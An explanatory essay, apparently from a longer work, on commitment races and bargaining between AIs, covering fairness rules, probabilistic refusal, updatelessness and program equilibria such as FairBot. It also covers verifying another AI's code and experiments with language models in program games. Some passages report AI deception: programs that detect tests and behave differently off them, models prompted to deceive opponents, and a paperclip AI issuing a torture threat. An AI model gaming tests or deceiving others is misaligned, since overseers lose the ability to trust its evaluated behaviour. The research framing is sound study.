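An AI can work out what a rival will have committed to without observing it, and this can favor the weaker AI. Suppose an older AI has a computer the size of a galaxy, and a younger one has a computer the size of a planet. The younger AI can't simulate the older one, so it binds itself to demand 90% of whatever they will divide, without knowing what the older one will do. The older AI discovers this commitment by simulating the younger one and, if it is a consequentialist, settles for 10%. The younger AI's commitment is logically first because that AI was too weak to predict its rival before making it.

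Clock time doesn't determine which AI committed first when they are this far apart. If each commits before light from the other's commitment could reach it, observers moving at different speeds will disagree about the order.

The older AI can protect itself by choosing not to simulate its rivals, much like a driver who wears a blindfold. A reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that such a driver can't see a steering wheel fly out of the other car, so the other driver gains nothing by throwing it. Kokotajlo answered that the drivers can still crash if each wrongly expects the other to be watching. Choosing not to simulate a rival also prevents an AI from learning about the rival's good intentions.

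Yudkowsky is suspicious of any theory in which the agent with less computing power wins. He started working on decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. He suggests treating commitment races with the same suspicion.

### Two definitions of fairness

The AIs in a commitment race need not be greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

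We can see how small the disagreement might be by adding numbers. Suppose two AIs, A and B, must divide a territory, and both get nothing if they fight. A's utility is the square root of its share, and B's utility is simply its share. If x is A's utility, A holds x² of the territory and B holds the rest, so B's utility is

y = 1 − x².

Nash's rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. Here that product is x(1 − x²), which is largest when 3x² = 1, or x = 0.577. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Each could get at most 1, so the rule sets x equal to y. Solving x = 1 − x² gives x = 0.618.

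| | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Each demands what its preferred rule would give it | 38.2% | 66.7% | 0.618 | 0.667 |

A does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and B does better under Nash. If each insists on the rule that favors it, their demands add up to 104.9% of the territory. They fight over the extra 4.9%, and both end up with nothing.

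Both rules are reasonable, so two sincere AIs could easily disagree about which is fair. Suppose A becomes unable to hold more than half the territory. Neither side was proposing to give A that much, and Nash's rule still gives it a third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule cuts A's share to about 27%, because the most A could get has fallen. Defenders of Nash's rule will say that an option nobody was going to choose shouldn't affect the outcome, while defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule will say that a side with worse prospects has a weaker claim. An AI might adopt either view long before it knew which would benefit it.

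### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only among agents that react foolishly when someone presents them with a commitment. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. A responder who is known to accept any offer can expect $1. A responder who always refuses less than $5 gives proposers no reason to offer less, but gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes that $4 is fair.

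Yudkowsky's solution is for the responder to accept unfair offers just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4, the proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 and would have done better to offer an even split.

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance that the responder accepts | Responder's expected gain |
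|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | Just under 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | Just under 71% | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | Just under 56% | $0.56 |

The responder treats an offer the same way however the proposer came to make it, so the proposer gains nothing by being logically first. Even if the proposer bound itself a billion years ago to offer only $4, the responder still refuses about one time in six.

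The policy also works in Chicken. If A has thrown out its steering wheel, B swerves with a probability just under 10 in 11. A's expected payoff is then slightly below the 0 it would have got if both had swerved. If each player would lose 1,000 in a crash, rather than 10, B can deter A by crashing about once in 1,001 times. B's expected loss is about 1.8 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, compared with 1 if it always swerves. So B can deter threats with much the same expected loss however destructive a crash would be, provided that it can control the odds precisely.

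In the fairness example, the policy prevents most of the damage. Suppose A proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. This would give A 0.618, but B thinks A deserves only 0.577, so B accepts with a probability just under 0.577/0.618, or about 93%. Each side's expected payoff is then about 0.577. If B proposes the Nash division instead, A also accepts about 93% of the time, and the expected payoffs are 0.535 for A and 0.618 for B. The two AIs fail to agree about 7% of the time instead of always, and neither gains by exaggerating its idea of what is fair. Only one of them has to be flexible for this to work, but it doesn't work if both have already bound themselves to fight over any unfair demand.

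The responder also needs to know how much the proposer wants what it is asking for. Suppose A has square-root utility and wrongly believes B does too. A will accept B's demand for two-thirds of the territory about 96% of the time instead of 93%. B then expects 0.642, more than the 0.618 A considers fair, so B gains from its demand. An AI that has never met its rival could easily make this mistake. If it knows nothing about what the rival wants, the safe way to discourage threats is to refuse every time, which brings back much of the risk of war.

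### What probabilistic refusal assumes

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this policy solves the problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts it or the other agent chooses its own policy in response. He finds neither assumption plausible.

Capable agents often converge on the same methods because some methods work better. But the best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining. An AI that has mostly dealt with pushovers will learn different lessons from one that has mostly dealt with fanatics. DiGiovanni adds that two AIs could share a decision theory and still describe the problem differently or rely on different evidence. They might also have to make important decisions before they are capable enough to converge.

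The other assumption is that a proposer will see the responder's policy and adjust to it. DiGiovanni points out that the responder refuses to adjust because it doesn't want the proposer to exploit it, and the proposer may reason the same way. Suppose the proposer thinks $6 for itself is fair and has committed to punishing anyone who holds out for an even split, hoping that others would learn of this policy and give way. When the two meet, each has a policy meant to change the other's behavior, but neither can change its own policy, so both lose some money.

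In a discussion of the problem, Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would try to outdo each other like this. He said he would refuse the offers of any agent that tried, however clever it was. His opponent agreed that a superintelligence could behave this way, but saw no reason to think that most would. An AI has good reason to be stubborn if it believes that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does.

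An older proposal by Yudkowsky has a similar weakness. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair. If the other side refuses, it proposes a series of outcomes, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. For example, it might go from 100 each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then to 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness differ greatly, the two sides meet at a deal that wastes something but is much better than war, and neither can gain by opening with a more selfish offer.

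DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, that suggests this procedure to a misaligned AI, Clippy. Clippy declines because it is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and because it worries that if it agrees, Friendly will know that the worst outcome is ruled out and will demand more. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had refused, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking an ordinary promise.

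DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. But he objects to the idea that intelligence makes the problem disappear. Two AIs can both know that war is wasteful and still each decide that a larger share is worth a small risk of war.

### Learning more without losing ground

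Updateless agents face a difficult choice about what to let their decisions depend on. They may therefore be less able to avoid foolish races to commit first than their willingness to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging suggests.

Counterfactual mugging also works with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An AI that hasn't calculated the digit should accept the bet, but if it decides based on what it knows, it will refuse to pay once it learns that it lost. It therefore has a reason to keep its decision independent of the digit, even though the digit might be useful for something else.

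In bargaining, the other side's demand corresponds to the digit. An AI that lets its own demand depend on the other side's can avoid a war, but it also lets the other side control it. Ignoring the other side's demand prevents that control but may lead to a fight. Even briefly considering what the rival is likely to want could give the AI information that it would later wish it had ignored. The decision theorist Abram Demski has described a meeting of two updateless agents as a race to make the least informed decision.

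Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to be afraid to learn something, because it can then do what its earlier self would have wanted it to do with the information. His critics agree that the agent doesn't need to remain ignorant. But its earlier self had to use its earlier beliefs to decide which facts should affect its later behavior, and agents that started with different beliefs will make different choices. An agent can't avoid this by looking at all the facts before deciding which to use, because its decision would then depend on all of them.

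A natural compromise is for an agent to use whatever it learns by thinking and to be updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But a rival that is also updateless about mathematics and reasoning might exploit it. Two AIs might also disagree about whether a particular fact counts as an observation.

Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, addresses a different weakness, which is that an ordinary updateless agent may be bound by a plan it made when it knew very little. An open-minded agent does what its earlier self would have committed to if it had been aware of the possibilities the agent has since discovered. Suppose A vowed to punish any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky share because it had never heard of Nash's rule. If A is open-minded, it can reconsider when it learns of the rule.

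DiGiovanni agrees that this prevents mistakes caused by overlooking something. But it doesn't help if A knew about Nash's rule all along and decided to ignore B's demand so that B couldn't influence A. If B did the same, the two are playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices. Whether they crash depends on what each believed about the other at the start, and nothing guarantees that their beliefs will match.

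It is also unclear whether agents that bind themselves early do better in the long run. An AI that commits to aggressive demands may do very well on average and still be ruined in most cases, like a gambler who stakes everything on each bet. More adaptable AIs avoid ruin, but they may gradually lose their resources to those that threaten them. Some researchers who have tried to formalize updatelessness think it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same form of it.

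Greater intelligence may not help either. An AI that gets better at Go will beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. If both sides get better at finding agreements and at finding ways to take a little more, the balance between them could stay the same.

### Is there any need to hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that AIs can think properly before they commit, because they face only two deadlines. An AI must commit before it simulates other AIs to read their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes so long that simulating it would take other AIs too much computation. Neither deadline is urgent, so the AI has time to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with other AIs' demands.

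If the demands still overlap a little, the author proposes a graded punishment to keep the damage small. Suppose each of two AIs demands 51% of a pie, which leaves 49% for the other. Each destroys anything that the other holds above 49%. It also destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each AI's final share f then satisfies

f = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − f),

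which gives f = 47. The AIs need the additional punishment because otherwise greed would cost nothing. An AI that demanded 70% would still keep 49% against a rival that demanded 51%, and would do much better against a rival that asked for only 30%.

The same formula shows what happens if both AIs demand more.

| Share that each AI demands | Share that each AI ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
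| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

Under this rule, the two sides lose three points for each point above an even split. In the fairness example, where the two demands exceed the territory by 4.9%, A would end up with about 28% of the territory and B with about 57%. They would destroy about 15% of it instead of losing everything.

The author soon became less confident. On 13 April, he noted that an AI might accidentally imagine a rival accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing to anything. He still gave his solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later he reported a possibly fatal flaw.

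The flaw concerns rivals that will never change their demands whatever anyone does, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. An AI would like to refuse such demands to discourage others from making them. But it could make an exception for a rival that committed before it could have known about the exception. Yielding to this rival avoids a fight, and it doesn't seem to encourage anyone, because the rival wasn't counting on it. If many AIs make this exception, however, an AI that commits in ignorance gets what it demands, and committing early is an advantage again.

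A commenter suggested that refusing a rock's offer punishes whoever decided to become one. If AIs often exploited others by turning themselves into rocks, everyone would learn to suspect rocks and refuse their offers, even when a rock's origin was hidden. The author thought this might be a better argument than his own. The argument requires a simple AI to be influenced by the way much more complex AIs will respond to it. He found this hard to believe at first, but then considered that a complex mind might decide by simple rules that a simpler mind could understand.

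A protocol called Boomerang would slow the race by making every commitment provisional. A shared registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, records when each party commits. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the party submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw it. The later party's decision may depend on the earlier party's, but not the other way round.

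Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a delay of one minute. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. After one second, Alice commits to driving straight. Bob hasn't noticed and does the same a second later. They would be certain to crash without the protocol, but it lets Bob learn that he committed second. He then submits a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice confirms hers, so she gains 10 and Bob loses 20.

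They could also use the delay to find something better. Bob might offer to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. If an added rule lets Alice base her decision on this offer, she gains 11 and Bob loses only 1.

This might be useful for AIs that share a planet, if the registry becomes so widely used that nobody would trust a commitment made elsewhere. It would do little for AIs of different origins before contact, because they have no shared registry. Even if two AIs in neighboring galaxies agreed to set one up, the delay would have to be longer than the millions of years a signal takes to travel between them. Bob might also drive straight despite being second, hoping to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

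### What people who build AI could do

Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they may not be among AIs. AIs can bind themselves more firmly than people can, and can more easily prove that they have done so. Their victims may find it harder to retaliate. AIs may also care less about their reputation if they doubt that other powerful agents exist to exploit weakness.

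Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly optimistic about mature AIs. In later discussion, he predicted that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations better than humans do. He pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He worries about the period before an AI matures. Its makers might build it as a narrow consequentialist, or it might become one because that way of thinking works well enough when there are no other agents around. By the time it can rewrite itself to be wiser, it may already be in a race to commit first.

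Wei Dai is less hopeful. He has worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and is unsure that a good solution exists even in theory. He also notes that humans often give in to threats, including imaginary ones, so AIs that learn from humans or defer to them may do the same. A powerful AI elsewhere could then make an extreme demand, such as that a civilization build an AI that serves the powerful one and let it take over.

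A little evidence suggests that training can change how an AI approaches such problems. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that trained the language model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, defecting always scores higher than cooperating against the same opponent, so training can favor defection and the reasoning that leads to it. After the training, Kimi was more sympathetic to causal decision theory even when it answered abstract questions. This is a short study of one model, but it suggests that developers may unintentionally influence how an AI bargains.

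Whether an AI can take part in a race at a distance also depends on how well it can predict others. Chan (2025) argues in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* that interactions without any communication could be very important. But in a comment on another experiment, Chan points out that different models may need quite advanced capabilities to cooperate without communicating. A model that expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with a model that exploits it, and Chan cites some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had this weakness. Developers might therefore be able to test for these abilities before they become dangerous.

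The most direct advice is to avoid irrevocable commitments early. Kokotajlo says when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself. Developers could keep a young AI in the same position by preventing it from permanently changing its own decision procedure. They should also be careful about making such changes themselves. Training an AI to follow a particular rule of fairness, with no protection against rivals that follow a different one, could lock in the kind of disagreement that A and B had.

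Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) raises the more unusual concern that people or AIs might learn too much too early, since we have no formal decision theory that protects agents from being harmed by information. For example, an agent that follows evidential decision theory can influence only what it hasn't yet learned about. Finnveden suggests it might be good to prevent early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. He also warns that careless thinking about the problem could make it worse.

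A story in the April 2025 post illustrates the risk. In 2050, humans with an aligned superintelligence simulate other ways history could have gone, out of curiosity. In one simulation, they find an AI that wants only paperclips and has realized that someone may be simulating it. It announces that it will one day simulate its observers and torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. They inspect its code and see that the threat is sincere. They would have been safer if they had never looked, or if they had first made themselves unable to give in.

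The post recommends making this commitment before running any such simulation, which conflicts with the advice to avoid early commitments. Kokotajlo has suggested a more modest step, in which an AI keeps studying mathematics, physics and the general theory of bargaining, but puts off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might have committed to until it has found a strategy with good properties. The AI would then need to restrict only the order of its research, and could leave its demands open.

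Even if a distant neighbor is already predicting what an AI will do, a hasty commitment helps only if the neighbor predicts it correctly and is willing to yield. Developers can postpone most of the problem by instructing an AI to consult them before making any such decision, especially if it believes it has no time to ask. They may still have to prepare some safeguards before a dispute begins, such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off. An AI that waits until it is in a dispute may be unable to make such a safeguard credible.

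## AIs that let each other read their code

Like Parfit's hitchhiker, an AI benefits from committing itself only if others can tell that it has. If two AIs could read each other's code, each could check for itself what the other would do.

Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) developed it from the observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

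The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the players choose their actions directly, both have reason to defect, so both get 0. In the program game, they choose programs instead. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player keeps theirs.

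### Cooperating with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program compares the opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 0, so B has no reason to switch.

This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that if one player adds a comment to its code, which has no effect on what the program does, the other player's program will defect. Two AIs from different galaxies would never write the same program character for character unless one of them had sent it to the other.

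### Cooperating after a proof

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues look for a sturdier approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

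The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from FairBot's code alone. According to Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

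1. Construct a statement L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Logicians have a standard way of doing this.
2. Suppose L has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so there is also a proof that L has a proof. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of P.
3. So if L has a proof, P has one too, and by FairBot's code P is then true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if L has a proof, then P is true. But this is just what L states, so L now has a proof.
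5. By step 2, P has a proof as well. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Peano arithmetic can carry out every step of this reasoning. Bárász and colleagues add that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms. This is much more promising for AIs of separate origin than a search for exact copies. A real machine can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

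A more trusting program can do worse. Duclaux and colleagues consider one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When it meets a copy of itself, a proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they do defect. Against a FairBot with the same limit on its proofs, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled this second case, previously an open problem, with an argument from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. Since FairBot is never exploited, it must be the one that defects.

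FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although from a selfish point of view it would do better to defect and get 3. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof using the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom because FairBot defects against a defector only when its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that such a search fails.

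The table shows what the program on the left earns against each of the others.

| | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An AI that prepared for contact by making itself unconditionally kind would be in the fourth row. It would do well against a FairBot and badly against a PrudentBot.

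### Simulating the opponent

A program could run its opponent's code instead of looking for a proof. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, and neither ever acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

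When two of these programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.05, it contains 20 runs on average and goes past 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, up to the original, so both players always cooperate.

To see why neither player would switch, suppose B submits a program that cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and B's expected payoff works out to

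3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

With ε = 0.05, B gets 0.15 if it always defects and 2 if it always cooperates. B would gain by defecting only if ε were above two-thirds. Because of its protection against endless loops, the program loses 0.05 on average to an opponent that always defects.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two players can use different values of ε. A FairBot can also cooperate with one of Oesterheld's programs. If FairBot proves that the other program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and the other program then certainly cooperates too, whether it copies FairBot's move or stops early. Löb's theorem again shows that such a proof exists. Two AIs could therefore prepare in quite different ways and still cooperate when they met.

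Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation also has the advantage of treating two programs the same if they act the same. But it may take far more computation than a weaker AI has, since the weaker AI would have to run the stronger one's mind about 20 times. The weaker AI might still prove something about a small part of the stronger one's code, if that part alone determines how the stronger AI treats newcomers.

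### Code doesn't choose the deal

When AIs can read each other's code, far too many agreements become possible. As *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarizes it, Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" that any outcome giving each player at least what it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium, even if they play only once.

In the example, each player can guarantee itself 0 by defecting. Suppose both submit a program that checks for an exact copy and, if it finds one, has B cooperate while A defects half the time. A gets 2.5 on average and B gets 0.5. B would get at most 0 if it submitted any other program. If A defects two times in three, A gets about 2.67, B gets nothing, and B still can't gain by switching. The same deals with the roles reversed are also equilibria, and so is mutual defection.

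The AIs still have to settle on a deal, and reading each other's code doesn't help with that. Two AIs that disagree slightly about fairness could write programs that reject each other's terms, even if each understands the other's program perfectly. If one AI can finalize its program before the other does, the commitment race becomes a race to submit a program first.

Duclaux and colleagues found some reason for optimism about which equilibrium would emerge. They took eight programs, including one that works like FairBot, and identified three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperate and get 2, in another they cooperate some of the time and get 1.5, and in the third they always defect and get 0. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population that started as a random mix ended in full cooperation. But this process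 needs many encounters for bad programs to die out, so two AIs that meet only once, with millions of galaxies at stake, can't rely on it.

### Is the code real?

So far each player has known for certain what the other's program is. Suppose instead that A thinks there is a probability p that B is a FairBot, and that otherwise B is a defector disguised as one. If A cooperates, its expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p). If A defects, B will defect too in either case, so A gets 0. A should therefore cooperate if p is above one-third. If A would lose 1,000 instead of 1 by being betrayed, p must be above about 99.8%. An AI that could lose everything by trusting a stranger would therefore need to be almost certain about the stranger's code.

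Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the game without code reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. They warn that testing a program's behavior has the same weakness if the program can tell which situations are tests, because it can then behave well on the tests and differently on everything else.

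Partial information can be enough, though. In another experiment with the same eight programs, each program received only a hint about which one it was facing. Programs that cooperated when they were at least 50% confident in their opponent could sustain full cooperation once the hint removed 14% of the uncertainty about its identity. Those that required 80% confidence needed a hint that removed 48%, and those that required certainty needed one that removed all of it. These figures come from one way of generating hints, and from players who knew all eight possible opponents, which an AI meeting an alien would not.

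Sending its code would not be enough either, because the alien could hide a trap in it. *Constructability*, a forum essay on building AIs from ordinary readable code, cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in code that looks acceptable. The alien could also send code that it doesn't run, or run the code on one machine while another machine commands its fleets.

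People already face smaller versions of these problems. MINT Lab's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator could approve code without reading it and still know that it couldn't leak the evaluator's questions. The code would run inside a sealed computing environment only after both parties had approved it. The pilot fell short because nobody could fully inspect some of the proprietary code. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a simple way for rivals to monitor a building full of computers. As long as they know about every cable, an optical splitter, which contains no electronics, can copy every signal that enters or leaves, so both sides can process the same data on their own machines.

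An AI might also try to identify the other's hardware by timing it. It could write a program that finishes in ten seconds only if it runs directly on a particular chip, with no other software in between. But this requires knowing the chip, and an alien might have a faster one.

### Building a successor together

On SL4, the mailing list where Nelson had posted his promise, Tim Freeman proposed a way around forged code. An AI proves what its code is by building a new machine from scratch while the other AI watches. It then hands its resources to the new machine and shuts itself down. The other AI doesn't have to trust anything it didn't see being built.

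Wei Dai extended this to two AIs that want to merge:

1. They bargain until they agree on a program for their successor.
2. They build the successor together, and each checks that it runs the program they agreed on.
3. Each gives its resources to the successor and shuts down.

The obvious danger is that one AI transfers its resources to the successor and the other doesn't. Dai proposes writing the program so that going first is safe. If only A has transferred its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would have alone. It carries out the joint plan only once B has transferred its resources too, so neither AI can gain by holding back at the last moment. This is one way two AIs could carry out a values handshake.

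Dai conjectured that AIs could reach the same agreements by reading each other's code as by merging, since two AIs that could read each other's code would probably both switch to the same program and so act as one machine. Other forum users tested this with a simple game. Each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the players carry out the plan, and otherwise each uses its fallback. The users found that this game, like Tennenholtz's, allows any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, so it also leaves open which deal the players would choose. Dai accepted this and said he was trying to remove the need for courts to enforce agreements, not the need for bargaining.

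A more serious weakness is that watching the construction shows what the new machine is but not what the old AI has kept. Suppose A and B have 100 units of resources each and agree to build a successor that divides everything equally between their goals. If A secretly keeps 10 units, A's goals get those 10 plus half of the remaining 190, or 105 in total. The gain is modest, and a hidden copy of A would be foolish to attack a successor with 19 times its resources. But if a small hidden force could do enormous damage, B might refuse to merge.

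Distance makes this much worse. Two AIs could jointly build a machine at their border and both watch every atom go into place, but neither could see what the other had stored millions of light-years behind it. An order to hand over those distant resources would also take millions of years to arrive, and whatever was in charge there by then might refuse to obey it.

### Trusting a character instead

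In 2026, a forum writer proposed that people look for an "honorable" AI, one that keeps its promises even to those who can't check on it. People would first simulate many societies of AIs that know nothing about our world. They would read the AIs' private discussions until they found one, of roughly human intelligence, that never lies and can reliably make itself into someone who will do what it has promised. They would then reveal themselves and offer it a deal, such as half the universe in return for preventing anyone from building dangerous AI for a thousand years.

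An AI that never lies can agree to a deal only if it means to keep its promise. Because it prefers the deal to no deal, it changes itself into an AI that will keep the promise, and then truthfully agrees. The writer thinks such AIs are rare but far easier to find than an AI that happens to share human values. A rough guess is that they make up at least one in ten billion of the minds that something like biological evolution might produce.

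The writer argues that an AI should be honest even with people who can't read its mind, because they will then make it offers as well. Members of a society also need to be honest with each other about what they would do, or they couldn't plan together, and an outsider can learn by listening in. In the writer's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver is too far away to read the stranded man's face, but learns whether he would pay by using a microphone to overhear him talking to himself.

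A critic replied that we are not very good at predicting what an alien will do. People who are alike find it easy to be honorable to each other and may sincerely believe that their principles apply to everyone, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat something very different. An AI would gain more by being honest only with those who can tell whether it is. Even if it meant its promise, it might reconsider once it became smarter. The critic thought that we should probably break a promise we had made to aliens that eat babies. The proposal's author could not name anyone who they were more than 90% sure would make such a promise to aliens and keep it.

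The critic's objection is even stronger for AIs that meet in space. The humans in the plan own the simulation and can read everything the AIs write to each other, including messages the AIs think are private. An AI approaching an alien has no such access, and the alien has had plenty of time to prepare a flattering history of itself. A much more powerful AI might manage to simulate a newcomer's whole past and judge its character. The newcomer couldn't do the same, so it might be treated better for its good character but still not know whom to trust.

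### Language models in program games

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test how AIs behave in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand other players' code. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' titles, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

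Newer models would probably score higher, but these programs were short, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader. Being right 88% of the time might be good enough for the small stakes in the payoff table, but not nearly good enough if a betrayal meant losing 1,000.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each of the ten runs lasted ten rounds. In every round, each model saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played a ten-turn game. The game was either the prisoner's dilemma or one in which players collect colored coins on a grid, and a player loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's color.

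The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't do much better than those opponents. In evolutionary simulations based on the results, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could take over a population and stay in control in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximizers always won.

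This is weak evidence that readable code leads to cooperation. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on simple programs that repay cooperation with cooperation, which work well in a ten-turn game even when no code is readable. A meeting between two AIs in space may be closer to a game played once. The experiment also guaranteed that the code each model saw was real, which is the part strangers would find hardest.

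Duclaux and colleagues instead used language models to prove what various programs would do when they met. Over two months, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics. A separate proof checker verified every theorem, so nobody had to trust the agents. Two AIs could in principle exchange proofs about themselves and check them in the same way. But Duclaux and colleagues stress how far their toy programs are from large neural networks. Nobody yet knows how to prove much about how those networks behave. A superintelligence could get around this by leaving its dealings with strangers to a separate program, short enough for anyone to analyze. It would then have to convince the strangers that its fleets obey that program.

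## Changing one's own goals so that threats do less harm

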